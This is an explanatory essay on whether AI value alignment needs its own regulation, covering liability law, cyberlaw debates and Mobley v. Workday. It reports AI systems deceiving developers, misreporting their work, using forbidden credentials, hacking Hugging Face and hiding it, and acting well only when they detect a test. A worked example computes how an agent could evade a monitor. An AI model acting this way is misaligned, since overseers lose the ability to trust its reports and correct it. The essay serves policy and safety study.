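# Does value alignment need special treatment, or is ordinary regulation of AI harms enough?

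## What is being asked, and what would count as special treatment?

Value alignment is the effort to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system's goals and behaviour fit human values. Companies and governments now give AI systems many tasks that people used to do. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes the resulting risk that a system will carry out its task in a way that people dislike or that endangers them. Legal scholars, engineers and politicians disagree about how to respond. Some want rules and institutions aimed at alignment itself. Others think existing law on faulty products, biased employers and computer break-ins is enough, provided that someone enforces it.

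Alignment has two parts: choosing the values (the normative part) and getting the system to act on them (the technical part). *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) traces this division to a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes the two parts as interdependent. The normative part supplies guidelines, which the technical part puts into practice using methods such as training data and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

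Direct alignment means that a system does what its operator wants, and social alignment means that it serves the other people it affects. Either can fail while the other succeeds. A lender's scoring program might do exactly what the lender wants and treat applicants unfairly, because the lender wanted the wrong thing. Or the lender might want fair scores and get a program that has learned to use postcodes as a stand-in for race.

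The usual definition does not settle whose values count. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) starts from this gap. Researchers can work around it for a while, but legislators would find that harder, because a statute requiring developers to align their systems with human values would leave a court to decide whose values those are.

### The four issues and the ordinary tools

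Automation raises four familiar ethical issues: inequality, bias, dependence and cybersecurity. Inequality can grow when a company buys software to answer the calls its staff used to take, because the owners keep the savings and the staff lose their wages. Bias can arise when an employer screens job applicants with a program that scores one group lower than another. A teenager may become dependent on a role-playing chatbot, spending his evenings with it and withdrawing from everyone else. Cybersecurity is at issue when an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without approval of each one, accesses a computer without permission.

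Serious cases of the last two have already happened. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* reports that Google and the chatbot company Character.ai agreed in January 2026 to settle a wrongful-death suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used Character.ai's chatbot heavily and died by suicide. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

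The ordinary tools are the laws and policies that addressed such harms before AI, and they apply whether or not a computer is involved.

| Tool | How it works | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The injured person sues, and whoever is legally responsible pays | After the harm |
| Discrimination law | Employers, landlords and lenders may not treat people worse for their race, sex or similar traits; many countries also bar neutral-looking practices that fall harder on one group without good reason | Mostly after a complaint |
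| Consumer protection | Regulators and buyers act against misleading claims and unfair practices | Mostly after the sale |
| Computer-crime law | Prosecutors charge people who enter computer systems without permission | After the break-in |
| Sector regulators | An agency licenses and inspects one line of business, such as medicine, aviation or banking | Before and after |
| Tax and labour policy | Governments shift income and bargaining power through taxes, benefits and employment rules | Continuously |

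*The Alignment Mistake* (Slee, 2025) explains the two main forms of liability with a driver and a maker of explosives. The driver is liable for negligence, so after a crash a court considers whether he did what he should have done, and he may owe nothing. The maker of explosives is strictly liable, so she pays for the damage however careful she was.

These tools already cover most uses of AI, according to the Productivity Commission's *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate*. In it, a competition specialist at the Australian government body calls demands for new AI-specific rules largely misguided. India took a similar approach in the guidelines it announced in February 2026, which rely on existing frameworks and fill the gaps by amending the Information Technology Act of 2000, according to Hindustan Times' *Building a governance framework for AI*.

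Another approach starts from the harm itself. In an October 2026 article on the Homeland Security News Wire, a legal scholar complains that lawmakers have dealt with AI harms one technology at a time, for example with a statute on intimate deepfakes. The scholar would start with the interests that people want protected (privacy, autonomy, equality and safety) and derive obligations that apply across systems and organisations. Three of the four issues fit that list well. Bias harms equality, manipulation and unhealthy dependence harm autonomy, and a break-in harms safety and often privacy. Economic inequality fits badly, because "equality" in the article means freedom from discrimination, which has little to do with how money is distributed. The scholar acknowledges that the list is incomplete, but the poor fit is a first hint that the same kind of remedy will not work for all four issues.

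### Research, duty and state power

People who say that alignment needs special treatment may mean that it deserves its own research, that developers should have a duty to align what they build, or that the state needs new laws or bodies to deal with it. People in the debate don't separate these claims, so critics of a licensing agency can sound like critics of alignment research.

Someone can support research on value alignment and still oppose a new regulator. For example, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) sets out a research programme called legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The programme mainly uses existing law, so it does not necessarily need regulatory reform, though regulation could help with checking the results.

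Even the duty might not need a new statute. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, argues that responsibility can be traced through layers of human choice under existing legal principles, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. People choose the system's objective, train and align it, decide where to deploy it and with what safeguards, give it instructions as users, and monitor it (or fail to) after release. Hilbert thinks a developer who could not have predicted a particular output may still be responsible for a known kind of failure. If courts agreed, a company that rewarded the wrong behaviour in training could be negligent under existing law.

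This is a scholar's proposal, and no court has to follow it. Such a duty could only be a duty to take care, because a developer can hardly owe a guarantee of something that nobody knows how to deliver. *Acceptable Misalignment* considers the two options, building machines that are themselves moral agents and encoding values for machines to follow, and judges the current approach unlikely to succeed.

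Slee would go further and drop the category altogether. He borrows the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez's picture of law as a small set of boxes. If a case involves a houseboat, lawyers argue over whether it is a house or a boat, and one side wins. On this account, technology companies always ask for a new box instead. Social media platforms put journalism, advertising and gossip into a box called "content" and escaped many of the rules that bound publishers. Uber and Airbnb tried the same with work and lodging. Slee calls the result liability laundering and sees "alignment" as the next box.

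The history is a good reason to distrust a new category that *replaces* old duties. It is a weaker reason to distrust a new duty added to the old ones, because the injured person can still sue as before.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast address the regulation of AI as a technology, beyond its particular applications. But a law about AI need not address alignment. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by the count in the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decision systems to rogue AI. A ban on deepfakes has nothing to do with whether a system pursues the wrong goals. Special treatment here means duties, institutions or powers that exist because a system might pursue the wrong goals, and that go beyond the ordinary tools.

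### How far from ordinary government?

A measure can be special in that sense and quite mild, like a duty to publish test results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a way to gauge the severity in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" limits on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan treat extraordinary intervention as a spectrum, and they name three marks of it:

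- It is precautionary: it restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure can count without having all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They rank voluntary testing before release low on the scale and call export controls on chips modest. A licensing regime that let officials decide which models may be released would rank high. They think measures at that end have very serious drawbacks, and prefer to spend on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

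Their essay is mainly about misuse, where a person intends harm and uses AI to cause it. This affects how well the scale applies to alignment failures. When a criminal uses a model to write malware, a licensing rule that limits the model's release burdens a company that only made the tool. If an agent instead breaks into a computer that its operator never told it to touch, no criminal is involved and the developer is much more directly connected to the damage, so the same rule looks less like a restriction on a bystander. The rule is still precautionary, and whether it bypasses normal government depends on who enacts it and how.

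Precaution alone is also common in ordinary regulation. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the trials, and an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. Legislatures set up both systems by ordinary statute, and both bind the firm that makes the product. "Special" could therefore mean either a kind of tool that governments have not used before or a familiar tool applied to a new object. Requiring approval before release for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, would be a familiar tool, but regulators would have no established test to apply. A drug regulator can check whether patients recovered, but someone would have to define the equivalent measurement for an AI system's goals.

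### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a version of this argument about the internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on internet law that the subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". Courts hear many cases about horses, including sales, kicks and veterinary care, but a student who wants to understand them should study contracts and torts (the law of civil wrongs). He advised his listeners to develop sound general law and then apply it to computer networks. He also argued that lawyers knew too little about technology, since they had not yet settled the law on photocopiers and their predictions, including his own, were usually wrong.

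Easterbrook did want the law to adapt, and he proposed clarifying rules that the internet had made unclear and creating property rights in domain names. He objected to tailoring law to a technology that nobody could forecast, and that objection applies almost as well to AI.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that the special case could teach something general. He argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, market prices and architecture, meaning the built environment. In cyberspace the architecture is code. A rule against selling pornography to children worked in shops, where the seller could see that a customer was a child, but failed on 1990s websites, where the seller could not. A government could rewrite the rule or push for different code, such as a browser that signals that its user is a minor. Lessig saw little reason to expect that programmers, left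 to themselves, would build in the values that a society wants. This concern, raised two decades before the current systems, is close to the alignment problem, but it does not depend on software having goals.

Neither man gave a test for when a technology deserves separate legal treatment, but Calo (2015) did in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*. He calls a technology exceptional when its arrival in the mainstream requires systematic change to laws or legal institutions to preserve, or if necessary displace, an existing balance of values. The change must go beyond a few small adjustments to doctrine, but the rule of law need not break down. Railways qualify because they helped make negligence a general measure of liability, and so does radio, which led the United States to create a commission for it. Calo thought robotics would qualify too, partly because robots behave in ways nobody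 anticipated, while courts usually hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen.

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, accepted much of this but denied that a technology has fixed "essential qualities" that determine what law it needs. He argued that unpredictable behaviour troubles lawyers because existing doctrine has no easy answer to the injuries it causes, and that it would hold little legal interest if doctrine had one. This seems right, and it means that whether alignment needs special treatment depends as much on what the law can already do about each harm as on the AI systems themselves.

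### What to ask of each case

Three questions follow from these disputes, although none of the writers above poses them as a set.

If an AI system causes harm while doing what its operator wanted, better techniques for making systems obey would not have helped, and the fault lies with the operator's choice or with the rules that permitted it. If the system did not do what its operator wanted, the failure belongs to the technical half of alignment.

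*Is someone already answerable in law?* In 2024 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot to advise people who run businesses. It told them that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and dismiss staff for reporting sexual harassment, though nobody at City Hall had written those answers, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, classify AI systems as medieval English law classified dogs and their wild relatives, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone controls them. In this scheme MyCity is a Pomeranian, a low-risk animal with an obvious owner who must fix the mistake and compensate anyone it hurt. A wolf is a dangerous system with no owner, and Weinstock says in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that a person harmed by one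 has no one to sue.

*Can the harm be repaired afterwards?* An employer can pay back the tips, but money cannot undo a child's death. In Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* (2026), the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa criticizes American law for relying too much on enforcement after the event. She wants more emphasis on rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing or disclosure requirements. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski writes that lawsuits are a poor fit for AI harms because these harms tend to be systemic and large in scale, their causes are hard to prove, and some are still only risks. She adds that regulating by risk has its own problems, already known from other fields.

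The answers point to different remedies. If no one is answerable, the natural remedy is to extend liability so that someone is. If the harm is irreversible, there is a case for setting rules in advance, as drug regulators already do for products that have no goals. Only the question about the operator's wishes concerns alignment itself, and a system acting against those wishes does not by itself call for a new law. MyCity, for example, gave advice that the city never wanted, but according to the Berkman Klein account, an owner's ordinary responsibility was enough to deal with it.

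## Is AI different enough from other technology to make alignment a problem of its own?

Machines have always done things their owners did not want, but people don't treat a burst boiler or a failed brake as an alignment problem. Engineers look for the broken part, and a court decides who pays. Alignment is a problem of its own only if AI systems go wrong in some way that this process does not handle.

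Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argue that AI systems do go wrong in this way, but they first acknowledge that much of what goes wrong with AI also happens with older technology. Technology has always carried values. Baron Haussmann's redesign of Paris, for example, created open boulevards that let troops move quickly and made protest easier to suppress. Similarly, language-processing programs learned from their training text to associate certain jobs with men and others with women, and some medical diagnostic tools have performed worse for women and non-white patients. Gabriel and Ghazavi call this social value misalignment, because the technology falls short of the fairness that society expects. A badly designed paper questionnaire could be unfair in the same way, though software can spread the error further and obscure where it came from.

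### What learning adds

Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that AI differs from other technology because it is opaque and partly autonomous. Developers may be unable to explain why a model they trained recommended one action over another. To explain autonomy, Gabriel and Ghazavi use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of degrees of freedom. A hammer has none, because it cannot respond to its surroundings. A switch that flips when the temperature changes has one, because it can be on or off, and something has to control which. Ten such switches have 1,024 possible combined settings, and thirty have more than a billion, so the difficulty of control grows much faster than the number of parts.

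The networks inside AI systems contain enormous numbers of these switches, and developers do not set them by hand. The system learns from data or rewards how to turn inputs into outputs. It may learn a solution, or a way of failing, that surprises its developers.

The number of switches alone does not show that AI needs special treatment. A national power grid also has a vast number of possible states, and nobody proposes to align it with human values. But engineers wrote the rules that control the grid's switches, so after a blackout they can trace the fault to a rule or a part. This is much harder when the rules come from training and nobody can read them. The argument for special treatment therefore depends on AI being both opaque and autonomous. Today's AI agents are both, while much ordinary scoring software is only opaque.

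Because AI systems can respond to so many situations, we can also ask questions about them that would make no sense for a car, such as whether they are compassionate. Gabriel and Ghazavi write that this question concerns a standing disposition, meaning what a system would do across many circumstances, including ones that have not come up. They draw on virtue ethics, in which one honest act is not enough to call a person honest. An inspector can measure a car's braking distance, but can only infer a system's disposition from a sample of its behaviour, which may be misleading. A system can have a disposition in this sense without having a mind or bearing moral responsibility.

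### A goal with something missing

The standard illustration is an agent that researchers trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They rewarded it for points, expecting that it would learn to finish the race. Instead it went in circles, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and got a high score without ever finishing. The researchers had used the score as a stand-in for what they wanted, and the agent learned a way to raise it that didn't serve that goal.

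A made-up example shows how such a gap can hurt outsiders. An agent earns 10 points for finishing a task, such as compiling a report from restricted files. It can ask the files' owner for access, which works 40% of the time, or use somebody else's password, which works 90% of the time. The company forbids using the password, which does 100 points' worth of damage to other people, but the developer included neither the rule nor the damage in the agent's written goal.

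| Route | Chance of success | Score under the stated goal | Score if the damage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for access (permitted) | 40% | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 4 |
| Use the password (forbidden) | 90% | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 − 100 = −91 |

An agent that maximises the stated score takes the forbidden route. Greater skill makes this more likely, because a less skilled agent might never have found the password.

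Suppose the developer now subtracts a penalty whenever a monitor catches a breach. The forbidden route is ahead by 5, so the penalty has to cost the agent more than 5 on average. If the monitor catches one breach in ten, each detected breach must cost more than 50, since 50 × 0.1 = 5. As a general rule:

penalty > reward × (forbidden success rate − permitted success rate) ÷ chance of detection

If the monitor catches only one breach in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 500. If the owner of the files answers requests more readily and the permitted route works 85% of the time, a penalty above 5 is enough. Making the permitted route easier can therefore deter breaches as well as a harsher penalty does.

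A penalty just above 50 points works for this task but for few others. If the reward rises to 30 points, the agent returns to the forbidden route, because that route's lead before the penalty is 15 points, about three times the expected penalty. To make the agent account for the full damage, the developer would have to deduct 1,000 points for each detected breach.

Economists have applied the same arithmetic to crime since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s. A fine deters if its size times the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. But a fine is rarely the only thing that deters people. An employee may also dread disgrace or think it wrong to use a colleague's password, while the AI agent has only the restraints that its training produced.

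A court also cannot add a penalty to the training signal, as the example does with its 50 points. A legal fine falls on the firm, because the agent has no money and no legal standing, and it changes the agent's behaviour only if the firm retrains, restricts or withdraws the agent. Liability can give the firm a strong reason to write the missing 100 into the goal, but the firm still has to work out how. It would need to recognise and penalise every harmful route, and the agent may find routes that nobody listed.

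Gabriel and Ghazavi describe some partial remedies. Developers can build an agent that is uncertain about its true goal, which gives it a reason to consult a person. In the example, an agent that saw more than a 5% chance that the damage counts would prefer the permitted route, because at 5% the other route's expected score falls to 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 4, the same as the permitted route's. This works only if the agent considers the possibility that the damage counts. Developers can also limit the optimisation by having the agent choose at random among several high-scoring options, which makes an extreme exploit less likely but doesn't rule it out.

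Training makes rewarded behaviour more common in agents built on language models, but these agents do not calculate expected scores before every step. The example therefore describes the direction in which a badly chosen reward pushes an agent. Only testing can show how far a given system has moved in that direction.

### When the test changes the behaviour

The sums above assume that the agent cannot tell when a run is being inspected. If it can, it could take the permitted route in the one run out of ten that the monitor inspects and the forbidden route in the other nine. It would then earn 8.5 points on average. Inspections would find no violations, so it would never incur a penalty, however large the developer made it.

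*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, bases its case for regulation on this kind of failure. Its co-authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The article is about agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. If developers tell such an agent to maximise its reward and at some point withhold it, the agent has a strong incentive to stop humans from controlling the reward when it gets the chance. Deceiving people and evading their control would help it do so, as would behaving well during a test, so a test is unlikely to uncover the danger.

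More realistic tests do not solve this. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that a dangerous agent could do irreversible harm if developers tried it out in the real world. A regulator would have to choose between a safe test that the agent may recognise and a realistic one that may cause such harm.

Companies gamed regulatory tests before AI. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and the fraud came to light in 2015 after researchers measured emissions on the open road. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so prosecutors had people to charge and investigators had code to read. A trained AI agent could learn to game tests without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

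Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and tightly control the resources needed to build them. The premise also undermines much milder rules, because a licence that depends on passing a test gives little protection if the most dangerous agents are the most likely to pass. However, the argument concerns agents that plan far better than people, and researchers can measure whether weaker systems behave differently when tested.

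OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that they had trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of principles against covert action before starting a task. Covert action included secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, with more than 180 simulated settings in all, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

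That is roughly a thirtyfold improvement, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that awareness of a test made covert action rarer and that lack of awareness made it more common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the test, and the 0.4% rate doesn't show how the same model would behave in an office. The starting rate of 13% doesn't show how often models act covertly in everyday use either, because the researchers designed the settings to tempt them. The experiment also falls well short of the scenario in *Science*, because a model can behave better when its reasoning mentions a test without having any long-term plan.

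Even so, the finding casts doubt on developers' main tool. *Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (2026) argues that deception of developers should be its own risk category, because developers who misjudge a system cannot reliably fix its other faults. The deception can begin in training if a system complies selectively and so keeps its earlier preferences from changing.

A different kind of evidence comes from OpenAI, which announced on 28 September that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model, designed for complex tasks with less human help, fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes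 tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same model had become better at finishing its work. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off that comes with anything to do with safety and alignment. This resembles the password example, where the agent does better at the task by ignoring a limit. The press accounts give no rates or test designs, so they do not show how much worse the model was, and OpenAI has not yet found out what caused the change.

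### Safety outside the model

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an AI system can act against the intent of its developer or user, because people find it hard to specify an objective completely, but they place the main defence outside the model. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues this first for misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, a fraud that tricks people into giving up passwords. Doing so would require a great deal of private information about the user, and giving the model that information would break the security principle that a program should have no more access than its job requires. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people regardless of who wrote the message.

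They argue that the same defences would help against a misaligned system. An electricity company that secures its controls against criminals also makes them harder for a misaligned agent to reach. Auditing, monitoring, and the financial controls and safety rules that already surround important decisions add protection. On this view, a society can be reasonably safe from a system with the wrong values, much as a bank can be reasonably safe from a dishonest clerk.

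They also expect bad systems to fail early, because organisations will not let a system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less important work. A robot that breaks traffic laws or steals when sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible will not get a more responsible job. They think that agents trained like the one in the boat-race example would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. They also argue that the market for self-driving cars has rewarded safety. Waymo had the strongest safety culture and leads the industry, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

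An agent that recognises tests could pass all the early ones. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that deception is an engineering problem, though an important one, and that developers already look for it when they evaluate powerful models. Defenders can also examine the system's internals and use AI to detect deception. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that people do not know whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put its chance of hitting the earth in 2032 at about 2%, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, whose likelihood depends on events that nobody can observe in advance.

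In their essay of May 2026, they add that a "superhuman" ability need not create a new kind of danger. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of defence. They still expect the arrival of AI to be rough in places, as the early internet was when attackers had the upper hand.

The Astra decision supports their view in part, since OpenAI's tests found the deception and the company held the model back. But the Apollo result suggests that such tests may miss some deception. Kapoor and Narayanan also describe how the market failed to reward safety in social media. People can usually trace a car crash to a faulty product, but it is very hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm, and social media companies arguably neglected safety as a result. People affected by an AI agent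 may have the same difficulty tracing harm if the agent misreports its actions.

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal goes further and rejects the concept of misalignment. Its two authors, who have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims in environmental politics, find that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They call misalignment incoherent because people apply the word both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions by hacking a website. They argue that the concept also assumes humans share a single will, although armies are building autonomous weapons to kill people. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. The alarming incidents happened during training or testing, which they liken to the test flights of a prototype aircraft.

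The claim that alignment is an incoherent concept is the weaker part of the argument. Helping a user to make a bioweapon is a failure of social alignment, and hacking a website against instructions is a failure of direct alignment. Each failure is clear enough, though the word "alignment" covers both, which is a good reason to keep it out of a statute.

The essay's own account of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face describes a failure of specification. Training rewarded cheating that went undetected, so the agents learned to cheat and cover it up, and they did so again when they faced impossible tasks. The essay may well be right that the agents did not act of their own volition, but the specification problem does not depend on volition. The comparison with test flights is stronger, though it holds only if the company finds the fault before selling the aircraft.

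### The reply, and what both camps accept

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to speed up its own development and surpass human abilities within about a decade. Its reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that cautious institutions will filter out bad systems, arguing that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any formal decision by a hospital. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok publicly called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an update. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept consulting it.

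The AI Futures Project accepts that outside controls are valuable while AI stays near human level, and says they might work indefinitely if AI never gets much further. It expects them to fail against far more capable systems. Ordinary computer security assumes that the attacker has limited resources and that the defender can fully trust some of its own tools. Intelligence agencies cannot assume their agents are loyal, so they work to ensure that none are secretly working for the enemy. If the AI guarding a network is misaligned, adding more of the same AI does not help.

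The group also objects to classing some risks as speculative. It notes that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the prediction site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. It adds that in early March 2020 many people thought a Covid pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. This is a fair objection to ignoring a risk because nobody can put a number on it, but it does not show that the risk from AI is high. The group's case for that depends on its forecast of much more capable AI.

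In November 2025, members of the two camps published eleven points of agreement in Asterisk, under the title *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that nobody has solved alignment even for current systems, and that on the present course AI systems will stay misaligned, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. They therefore think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, keep it from controlling critical systems autonomously, and not rely on alignment as the only safeguard. Both camps want more alignment research.

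The *AI 2027* group and Kapoor and Narayanan still disagree about "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* group thinks solving alignment will be extremely important once such AI exists, because other controls will fail. Kapoor and Narayanan do not think such systems will come out of a laboratory soon, but they agree that if somebody deployed them within a decade, AI would no longer be a normal technology.

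Both camps also think the law should require developers of frontier models to disclose their safety measures and have independent auditors regularly evaluate the models. They reached this position from opposite views of how unusual AI is, so the case for disclosure does not depend on settling that dispute. Another critic, in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's reasoning but thinks their policy conclusions may be right. This critic thinks the West must not slow the development of its own defences precisely because AI is abnormal.

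A new technical problem can need its own research without needing its own law. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight because repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal of their cabins, a fault that the manufacturer's tests had not revealed. Engineers developed better ways of studying metal fatigue, and governments added requirements to their existing certification systems. The specification problem and the trouble with tests are at least as distinct as metal fatigue was. Whether regulators can apply what researchers learn about them under existing law depends on the harm. Aviation had an advantage because its regulators could already ground aircraft.

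## Does discrimination law already cover biased AI?

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when a manager turns down a woman because she is a woman. Disparate impact, which requires no intent, arises when an employer's neutral-looking practice shuts out one group at a higher rate than others. The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing test scores, which kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and it had never shown that either requirement measured the ability to do the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991. Britain and the EU have a similar rule against "indirect discrimination".

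A plaintiff has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice at issue and show that the practice caused the disparity. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed these elements in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in the leading case on AI hiring. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve the business as well with less disparity.

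A court can apply discrimination law to a program without having to infer the program's goals from its behaviour. If hiring software has learned to give lower scores to applicants from postcodes where most applicants are Black, the plaintiff must show that the software produced the unequal results, but not that anyone intended them.

### How large a gap counts

In 1978, US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for disparities in selection rates. An investigator divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a screening program passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67, which is below the threshold. The program would have met the rule if it had passed 48 women.

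The ratio ignores the number of applicants. Selecting six of ten men and four of ten women also gives 0.67, but chance could easily produce that difference. Courts therefore ask how many standard deviations the result is from what a sex-blind process would be expected to produce. The Supreme Court has treated more than two or three as suspicious. At these selection rates, the gap is about 0.9 standard deviations with ten applicants in each group and 2.8 with a hundred in each.

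With very large numbers of applicants, this second measure picks up tiny differences. If a program passes 50.5% of a million men and 49.5% of a million women, the gap is about 14 standard deviations, although the ratio of the pass rates is 0.98. Big software vendors handle millions of applications, so a court needs to know how large a gap is as well as how unlikely it is to be due to chance.

### Mobley v. Workday

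Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 without getting one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. Workday argued that the discrimination laws do not cover a software vendor.

Lin disagreed in July 2024. The federal laws on discrimination by race, age and disability define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A company that takes over one of an employer's traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants, can therefore be liable itself, whether it uses clerks or machine learning. But Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet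 takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a harder case, in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. The lawyer conceded that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Without the agency theory, nobody seemed to be liable for that discrimination. Workday wanted the court to leave any such gap to the legislature, but Lin held that Congress had already dealt with it by including agents in the definition of "employer."

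The judge dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination. He had argued that Workday knew of its tools' effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, knowing of an effect does not amount to intending it. The disparate-impact claims survived, so without that doctrine the federal case would probably have ended there.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged forty or over to join the age claim as a group. HR Dive reported that in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring such a claim. In June she let claims under California law proceed, and she allowed one plaintiff to argue that hiring tools can treat signs such as medical leave as a proxy for disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under the California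 statute Workday is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes that could include millions of applicants. Their experts found that rejections of Black applicants exceeded the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and those of women by more than 15, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If these figures hold up, chance does not explain the gaps. But they do not measure the size of the disadvantage, because in a pool of two million a gap of just over one percentage point can amount to 18 standard deviations.

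Workday filed its answer on November 10, 2026, opposing the classes and asking Lin to dissolve the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. For most of the 15,000, it says, there is no evidence that any feature scored them. It also argues that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. According to Workday, the data it handed over contain no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

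These arguments come from the defendant, and Lin will not hear them until March 9, 2027. But they target causation, the hardest point for an applicant to prove, because he sees only the rejection and cannot tell whether a program scored him or a recruiter never opened his file. If Lin dissolves the age group, its members could still sue one by one. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the cost would make that unrealistic. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has ruled on whether the software discriminates.

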